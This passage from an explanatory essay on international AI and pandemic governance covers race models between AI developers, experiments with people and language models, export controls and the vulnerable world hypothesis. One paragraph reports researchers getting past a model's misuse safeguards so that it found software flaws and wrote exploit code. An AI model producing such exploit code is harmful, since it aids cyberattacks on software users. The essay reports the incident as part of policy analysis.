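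No country can sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement yet, because signing must wait for an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them (WHO, 2025). WHO says the agreement will take effect 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it.

No pole has led these talks. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Brazil's ambassador was co-chairing them in November and that a French diplomat was due to join him. Negotiators have been seeking consensus, so any large regional bloc can hold up the annex. The main dispute is over what manufacturers must contribute. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would have to offer WHO a share of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they make them. The target is 20 per cent, with at least half of that donated. *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that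 developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they receive a pathogen or its genetic sequence. African countries have proposed that the countries or regions that supply samples and data keep control of them, and that manufacturers sign such a contract to get access.

Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that this gives the supplying countries much bargaining power, because a company may be able to get the same pathogen elsewhere. If ten countries have a virus and nine withhold it, the company can go to the tenth, so withholding is also a weakest-effort problem. Love would attach the obligations to the approval and sale of the finished product, where governments have more control over manufacturers. Pakistan's delegate replied that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access, and that countries will share faster if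 they can see what they get in return. Love is probably right about bargaining power, but his solution would give most of it to governments with large drug markets, including the United States.

Little would force a government to comply. A committee would review countries' reports and make recommendations, but the text describes it as "non-punitive". WHO would have no power to order a lockdown or a vaccination campaign, and the contracts would bind only manufacturers that chose to take part.

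The Assembly was due to approve the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks, as WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) records. The new target is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

### What kind of problem is AI?

**Training frontier models.** A limit on training requires restraint from every state that could host a forbidden run. At present, those are the United States, China and a handful of other countries with large data centres. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) therefore proposes building international rules on the control of compute, with an agency to monitor and harmonise national regulation. Members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with non-members. But the United States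 and China would also have to want the rule, and the United States wanted the Montreal Protocol far more than it now wants an AI treaty.

**Misuse of open-weight models.** Before a developer releases a model, its home government can block the release. If ten developers hold back a model that could help design a biological weapon and an eleventh publishes one, the ten have achieved little more than a delay. Once the model is released, people anywhere can run copies of it, so preventing misuse becomes a weakest-effort problem for nearly every state. Governments can still protect themselves by repairing software, stockpiling vaccines and screening orders for synthetic DNA, and some of these defences work even if other countries do nothing.

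AI Impacts classed the technical work of making very capable AI safe as a best-effort problem, because one country's solution could serve everyone. It expected governments to make a serious attempt at it if they were not racing each other. This is too hopeful about adoption. One laboratory may be enough to find a solution, but adoption is a weakest-effort problem, because every developer of dangerous systems has to use the solution, including those for whom it is slow or expensive.

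Sharing safety research can also be risky. Blomquist and colleagues warn that some of it makes AI more capable, so a government that publishes it may help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests that rivals start by cooperating on ways to verify agreements and on shared protocols.

Preparation for an AI emergency has a similar weakness. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that everyone would benefit from it, but the companies that slow down or keep staff and equipment in reserve would bear the cost. He proposes a public register in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to particular crises. A company that broke its promise might lose a deposit. A single government could start such a register for the companies on its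 own territory, without waiting for a treaty.

### When a dangerous ability becomes cheap

A limit on training needs just a few states to take part, but only while training is expensive. In the earlier example, a training run costs $300 million and its cost falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose the run produces a dangerous ability and a government will risk 0.01 per cent of its country's annual GDP on a secret project. The government could then afford the run if the country's GDP were at least 10,000 times the run's cost. The counts below are rough and use GDP for 2023.

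| Years from now | Cost of the run | Countries that could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 million | about 7 |
| 1 | $100 million | about 19 |
| 2 | $33 million | about 45 |
| 3 | $11 million | about 65 |
| 5 | $1.2 million | about 140 |

Many of these countries lack the engineers, and export controls could keep chips from some of them for years. But the table includes only governments, and many companies and some criminal groups can also raise $1 million.

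An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the danger in the first year of this example. By the fifth, the two countries would need the help of most of the world's governments or would have to police them. They might keep the number of governments down by controlling chips, but the number of chips needed would also be falling. At the same pace, a month-long run that needs 1,000 H100s today would need only about 12 after four years, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep without monitoring.

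## How the number of competitors changes the danger

As a dangerous ability gets cheaper, more governments and companies can make a catastrophic mistake with it. The total danger can grow with their number even if each stays as careful as before, and competition may also make each less careful. Because companies can be competitors too, a unipolar world can still contain a close race between companies in the same country.

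### One optimist is enough

Suppose each of N actors has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and these chances are independent. The chance that nobody causes one in a given year is 0.99ᴺ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, or about 2 per cent for two actors, 10 per cent for ten and 39 per cent for fifty. Over a decade, ten actors would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe.

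Even actors who aren't reckless can create this danger. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse. If any member of a well-meaning group can take a step alone, the group will take it too often, because the member who most overestimates its benefits decides for everyone. One of their examples is a team of scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV, where any one of them could publish the details and the others couldn't undo it.

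Suppose that publishing would do one unit of net harm. Each scientist estimates the net benefit with a random error (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one unit) and publishes if the estimate is positive. The chance that at least one scientist publishes is 16 per cent with one scientist, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten. For ten to be as safe as one, each would have to publish only if the estimated benefit exceeded about 1.1 units. Bostrom and his co-authors recommended deferring to the group, for example by voting. If nine scientists published only when a majority wanted to, the chance of a mistake would fall below 1 per cent.

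Experts can badly misjudge new technologies. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives the example of an early American hydrogen bomb test that released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated, because they wrongly assumed one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react.

The arithmetic changes if the actors are not independent. Laboratories that all rely on the same flawed safety test will make the same mistake. If the scientists all made identical errors, the chance of publication would stay at 16 per cent however many there were. The total risk also need not grow if newcomers only divide up existing work. If ten laboratories equally split the experiments that one used to run, each might have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, or about 1 per cent between them. An accident at one laboratory may also frighten the others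 into taking more care.

Rivalry can make matters worse by raising the 1 per cent itself, if competitors cut corners to win.

### The race to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Bova, Müller and Harack restate the version of that model in which every team knows how capable the others are in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

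Each team has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is called enmity. In a disaster everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

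Suppose the most capable team leads the next by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. It will accept defeat as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), or full safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

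More teams make the race closer. If each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ ÷ (n + 1). The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity 0.1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 14% | 53% | 75% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 83% |
| 10 | 38% | 82% | 91% |

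Ten teams on good terms are slightly safer than two with an enmity of 0.5. If the model is right, one can tell little about the danger from the number of competitors without also knowing how much each would mind losing. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then matters more to the result than skimping on safety does.

Bova and colleagues use this to argue for a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner had to give half its gains to causes that every company valued as highly as its own profits, enmity would fall by half. With two teams and a starting enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would drop from 67 to 42 per cent. The companies would have to trust the winner to pay, which may be hard if it has become more powerful than the courts.

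Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can increase the danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, they all choose a level of safety suited to an average race. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent when both teams know each other's capability. With full information, a leader that sees a rival close behind has to give up nearly all its safety to stay ahead. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they can't use what they know to watch each other and respond.

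### When more rivals mean more caution

Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In his model, each player deploys its own version of a technology and chooses how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the product stronger but raise the chance of crossing an unknown threshold that triggers a catastrophe for everyone. The risk to all players depends on whoever has the loosest restrictions. No player gains by being stricter than that, so in a stable outcome they all choose the same level. How safe that level can be depends on the player who most wants to win.

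The danger is greatest with two rivals. When N players have equally strong products, a small improvement raises a player's chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1) ÷ N², which is 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. With more players, a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins, but a catastrophe would harm the product's maker almost as much as it would with fewer players.

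This result depends on the players' preferences. By Polborn's formula, two rivals are more dangerous than three only if the player most eager to win would lose more in a catastrophe than it would gain by winning. If it would gain more by winning, three are more dangerous. The calculation also assumes that preferences stay the same as the number of players grows, but a newcomer might be more reckless than everyone already in the race, and one such player is enough to make the rest equally reckless. With any number of players, it is also stable for all of them to drop every restriction, because a single careful player would fall behind without making anybody safer.

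The two models differ mainly in how a newcomer changes the contest. In the race to the precipice, a newcomer tends to narrow the leader's margin, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. In Polborn's contest, a newcomer makes each competitor's chance of winning smaller and harder to improve. Frontier AI has features of both, since companies care about being first but several of them sell competing AI systems at the same time.

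### Putting numbers on a race between AI companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster three competing AI companies would go than they would under a common rule. In its model, the companies pass through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between research on more capable AI, safety research (fixed at 5 per cent) and customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company is better prepared at each stage but also spends longer in it. A catastrophe at one company ruins them all. Arriving early improves a company's chance of leading the market, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

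| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 75 per cent is an assumption. Gan took it and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. He then set the reward for arriving early at the level that would make three companies devote half their computing power to capability research. The other rows are the model's results. When Gan instead assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe for three racing companies, a common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69.

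The full common rule is also close to a ban, since it cuts capability research to almost nothing for more than five years. Gan chose it to maximise the companies' joint profits, without counting what customers would lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The last row of the table is a better guide to a rule governments might accept.

More companies race harder for two reasons. Gan gives each of N companies one Nth of the industry's danger, so a company that speeds up takes less account of the danger as N grows. Each new rival is also somebody else to take the market from. A company will wait another month only if doing so lowers its hazard (the monthly rates of danger, added up over the whole period) by at least

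N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the reward for arriving a month earlier and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. For three companies this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent. It is 5 per cent for two companies and 10.6 per cent for four. Under a common rule only the discount rate counts, so a month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by just 0.25 per cent.

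Because Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among the companies, the entire increase from 53 to 81 per cent comes from how they behave. If each new company adds its own danger instead, each may slow down as the field grows. Even then, the total risk rose in every case Gan tried as the number of companies increased from one to five.

If every company published all its research findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule. No company could get ahead, so none would win customers by moving faster. Each company's research would also advance everybody's AI, so it would have to take into account all the danger its work created. In practice, companies would withhold or delay some findings, which would restore part of the race. Gan considers accidents and loss of control but leaves out foreign rivals and misuse. Foreign rivals would also read the findings, and publication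 would give the same abilities to anyone who wanted to build a weapon.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, such as skilled researchers. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off, because a firm that dropped out would still face the danger from the others. Mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments can help under some of the conditions the paper examines. Polborn also co-wrote the model in which extra rivals lead to more caution, so the two models' disagreement about the effect of numbers comes from their assumptions.

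### Restraint by one company

If just one of Gan's three companies slowed to the pace of the common rule, the other two would cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of what the common rule achieves. (The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't limit speed at all.)

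Anthropic has tried a much milder form of restraint. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. A small effect makes sense, because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped. But the estimate measures only time, and if Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its model harder to steal, the benefit could be much larger than a few days' delay suggests.

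### Hidden progress

A company's restraint would achieve more if its rivals copied it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government telling them to. In their model, each firm can develop its AI at a maximum speed of 1, while safety knowledge advances at a constant speed g. There is no risk as long as safety knowledge can handle the more advanced of the two AIs. Once it can't, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", which means keeping their AI level with safety knowledge.

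The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α measure how much a firm's own progress raises its profits and β how much its rival's progress lowers them. If the hazard of racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last but universal racing can't, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these limits, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms would be better off pacing in this range, but neither can bring that about alone if it expects the other to race. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

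Secrecy makes racing more tempting. If a firm can keep a new model hidden for a time L before releasing it, it can race unnoticed and build a lead of L × (1 − g). With a delay of six months and g = 0.5, that lead equals three months of work at full speed. Its rival can start racing once it finds out, but it can't close the gap. In the middle range, pacing therefore survives only if the delay is short. Outside evaluators who work within companies and report on unreleased models, as METR has done at Anthropic, could shorten that delay.

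Armstrong and his co-authors found that information made a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that it makes restraint easier. The results differ because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep changing speed, so the threat of retaliation deters them from cheating when rivals can see it. Frontier AI looks more like this model, since companies release several models a year and adjust to what others do. In September 2026 the leaders of several rival companies, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, backed Amodei's call for pacing. But Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. In a larger group, each firm would have more rivals to watch, and one hidden cheat could restart the race.

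### Experiments with people and language models

All these models assume that competitors calculate well. *To regulate or not*, by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), instead models players who imitate whoever is doing best. A company that cuts corners develops faster but may lose everything it has earned. If unsafe companies are 1.5 times as fast and the finish is near, everyone is better off taking the risk when the chance of that loss is below 33 per cent, and companies choose safety without a rule when it is above 78 per cent. They need a rule only between those two figures, where everyone would be better off if all companies were safe, but unsafe companies still win.

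In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game online for money. The analysis covers 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player in front won a large prize but, unlike the loser, risked losing everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

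Both of the predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. People chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their opponents. If the players were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 80 per cent.

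The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had played safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of choosing unsafe development by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the careful competitor too.

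In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73 to 83 per cent for three of Google's Gemini models. People also varied more. When the researchers sorted the games into 11 patterns of play, human players appeared in all of them, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

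Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, which is the only direct test here of how the number of competitors affects behaviour. GPT-5-nano's rate of unsafe choices went from 16 to 27 to 22 per cent, and GPT-5.4-nano's went from 84 to 87 to 84 per cent. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed, so the test can't isolate the effect of adding a rival.

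The choices are also weak evidence of how AI agents would behave in a real race. Telling a model to play a risk-seeking executive instead of a cautious one raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules 97 per cent of the time but correctly updated the state of the game only 22 per cent of the time.

### More checks and more attempts at safety

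Having many competitors also has advantages. Competitors can find and publicise each other's mistakes, and staff who think their employer is careless can move to a rival. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. A sole developer would have no comparable rival to test its models, or to resist it if it abused its power. More actors also make a dangerous step less likely when several of them have to approve it, as in the vote among the nine scientists.

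More companies also mean more attempts to make AI safe. If each of ten companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of solving a safety problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent.

To compare this benefit with the added danger, suppose a company causes catastrophes at a rate of 1 per cent a year and finds a lasting solution, which everyone then adopts, at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The chance that catastrophe comes first is 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. With ten companies, that chance depends on which rate grows.

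| What grows tenfold with ten companies | Chance that catastrophe comes first |
|---|---|
| Both the danger and the attempts at safety | 9% |
| Only the danger | 50% |
| Only the attempts at safety | 1% |

In the first row, the extra companies bring the outcome sooner, whether good or bad, but don't change which is more likely. The second row applies if the companies draw on the same few safety researchers or all try the same methods. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors would expect something worse, because the firms in their model also move resources out of safety. The third row applies only if ten companies are no more dangerous in total than one, which is hard to believe if they are racing.

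All three rows leave out the weakest-effort problem of getting every company to adopt the solution, which a race makes harder.

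## Governing through one dominant state

A state far enough ahead of the others could end an AI race by ordering its own companies to slow down and making foreign ones do the same. Scholars have debated since the 1970s whether dominant states use their power to keep order, though they have mostly focused on trade and finance.

### Hegemonic stability theory

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger began the argument with *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973). He thought the slump became so deep because no country was stabilising the world economy by keeping its market open to foreign goods, lending abroad in bad times and rescuing banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to. The United States could afford it but was unwilling, and in 1930 Congress raised tariffs.

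Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an orderly world economy needs one dominant state. Such a state gains so much from order that it will maintain it even if nobody else contributes, like the state with 70 per cent of the world economy in the earlier example. It can also punish rule-breakers by closing its market to them or withdrawing its military protection. Yet the United States already had by far the largest economy in 1930, so Kindleberger's case suggests that a state needs the will to lead as well as the resources.

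Keohane accepted in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a dominant state makes rules easier to create, but denied that the rules must collapse when that state declines. Rules take much more effort to negotiate than to maintain. Governments learn about each other through them, and a government that breaks one agreement finds it harder to get the next. The American share of world output had fallen well below its post-war peak by the 1970s, yet governments kept cutting tariffs together. A dominant state could likewise use its lead to set up chip tracking and inspections that other states later help to run. But governments can usually repair a trade agreement after a breach, while a single secret training run might cause damage that no later penalty could undo.

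Snidal, who argued that a few large states can replace a dominant one, also doubted that dominance benefits everyone. In the earlier example, the dominant state pays 60 for a rule that brings it 70 and everyone else 30. If it can force the others to pay, it can charge them 30, which raises its own net gain from 10 to 40 and leaves them with no net gain. It could even charge them 50, which would leave them worse off than without the rule.

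Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison with AI than tariffs are. In the 1970s and 1980s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up secret weapons programmes, and both did, because they depended on American protection. The United States also cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, but soon resumed it because it needed Pakistani help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998. The United States had no equal in 2006, but North Korea still tested a nuclear weapon that year because it had little trade to lose and could shell Seoul if attacked. A dominant state's rules on AI would probably also work best on its allies.

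### Chips, clouds and chokepoints

A dominant state has milder tools than war. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain that global networks of money, data and goods tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). In AI, the first would help a state detect breaches of a rule and the second would help it enforce the rule abroad.

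The state also needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give orders to the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could use the international payment messaging system to monitor banks and cut them off, as long as they agreed with each other. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent but had no domestic institutions for shutting other countries out.

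The AI supply chain looks more like the payments system. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American, but ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the rules also apply to TSMC. ASML's best machines contain American parts, which gives the US some legal control over them, but it has had to persuade the Dutch government to refuse export licences.

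Supplying computing power through the cloud gives a company more control than selling chips, because it can close a customer's account in minutes, whereas a sold chip keeps working after relations with the buyer worsen. A cloud company can also see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is enough to notice a very large training run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models.

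| Tool | How soon it takes effect | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chipmaking machines | Years | Older machines, a domestic industry |
| Ban on chip sales | Months to years | Smuggling, domestic chips, renting abroad |
| Conditions on cloud access | Hours | Foreign cloud companies, false identities |
| Cutting off a model that runs on its developer's servers | Hours | Other companies' models, open-weight models |

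Washington has mostly used these tools to hold China back. To govern AI with them, it would have to supply chips to countries that followed safety rules and refuse those that didn't. The Biden administration came closest in January 2025 with its "AI diffusion" rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips freely, rivals could buy almost none, and most other countries faced a limit of around 50,000 advanced chips each over three years. Data-centre operators could get more by meeting security standards. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*).

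Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A government can use that advantage for purposes other than safety. In December 2025, for example, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip more powerful than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds.

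### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026 the US government applied an export control to AI models themselves. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse, for example in cyberattacks. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

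Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99 per cent of the time, and the government lifted the order on 30 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations the government had approved. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the government's request.

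The episode is good evidence that a leading state can act quickly and worldwide, but much weaker evidence that such action makes people safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, so a hacker who lost Fable could have switched to one of them. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this finding, and the government never published its reasons. Officials facing a new model with unusual hacking abilities may also have been right to stop it before investigating. But the order restricted only who could use the models, so Anthropic remained free to build better ones.

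According to Just Security, the order probably rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent chip companies such letters about particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. Anthropic says it wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set out in law. Foreign governments have nothing to comply with and no way to appeal when the order is a secret letter.

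They may face more of these orders. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, note that Anthropic had opened an earlier Mythos model to governments and institutions in 15 countries less than two weeks before the order. In a scenario they call "Chokepoint World", AI advances fast and the best models pull far ahead of cheap alternatives, which gives the United States the means and a motive to restrict access. If the alternatives stay close behind, as they were in June, cutting off access achieves little.

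### China's counter-leverage

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, 17 metals with uses that include powerful magnets. Since April 2025 exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of them, including two critical for the magnets in electric cars and missiles, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In October 2025 China announced broader controls that also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the American chip rules cover foreign factories.

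After a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump, China paused the October controls for a year and has since extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). In exchange, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had blacklisted. China had therefore used its own chokepoint to weaken an American export control.

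China has also suspended, until 27 January 2027, a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It has kept its ban on sales to the American military (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). These short extensions let Beijing threaten every few months to restore the controls. The threat will weaken if other countries open mines and refineries, but opening them takes years.

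On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI itself, in a draft that would add 40 technologies to its control list, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents built for defence. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that models with at least 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, could need an export licence, as could smaller models with certain world-leading abilities.

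The draft treats online access very differently from the American order. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreigners could go on using Chinese models through websites and apps, but a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the rules are final, companies must register certain transfers. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

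China's commerce ministry says the controls are partly meant to stop misuse, such as AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. If Beijing refused licences for dangerous open-weight models, it would block releases that Washington can't block alone, because the United States has no authority over what Moonshot publishes. Beijing could also use the licences to reward friendly countries and punish others.

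### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Export controls slow the spread of a technology but rarely stop it. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would happen if slowing it weren't enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one could be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is an imaginary world where anyone can make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials. Real nuclear weapons happen to be hard to build, but nobody knew in advance that they would be.

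The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features:

- States can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global problems when some states refuse to cooperate.
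- People have many different motives, so a few will do terrible things if they can.

Removing the last feature would mean changing nearly everyone's motives, so Bostrom looks mainly at the other two. Policing would have to be extraordinarily good. If one person in ten million wanted to use an easily made nuclear weapon, there would be 800 such people in a world of eight billion. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 7,600. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" that might achieve this. Everyone would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. Some form of global governance would have to impose this system in every country, because leaving out even one could allow a disaster.

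Bostrom doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he warns that such surveillance could support a worldwide tyranny. The argument also doesn't require one dominant state, since an alliance or an international body could enforce a ban. The argument applies most clearly to AI if a catastrophic ability comes to need so little computing power that the 12 or so chips in the earlier example are enough to produce it. As long as the ability still requires a large data centre, inspectors can monitor buildings instead of people.

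### A pause after one power has won

Some people who work on AI safety would use dominance for a narrower purpose. They expect that one country or coalition may eventually use AI to become stronger than all its rivals combined, perhaps strong enough to disarm them. The winner would then no longer have to race for fear of falling behind, so they want it to stop there for a long time instead of going on to build superintelligence. Many copies of an AI of roughly human ability would watch for secret projects. Making such an AI reliable enough for this limited job should be easier than making a superintelligence safe. Other countries would keep sovereignty in most matters but lose the right to build more powerful AI or weapons of mass destruction.

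Many supporters would much prefer an agreed pause before anyone wins, and see this as a fallback. Apart from whether any state could gain such an advantage, the plan depends on four premises:

1. The leader stops developing more powerful AI once its rivals are no longer a threat.
2. It makes few serious mistakes about what to forbid, or soon corrects them.
3. Acceptable people keep control of its power, and the arrangement can end.
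4. Rivals don't resist before its lead is secure.

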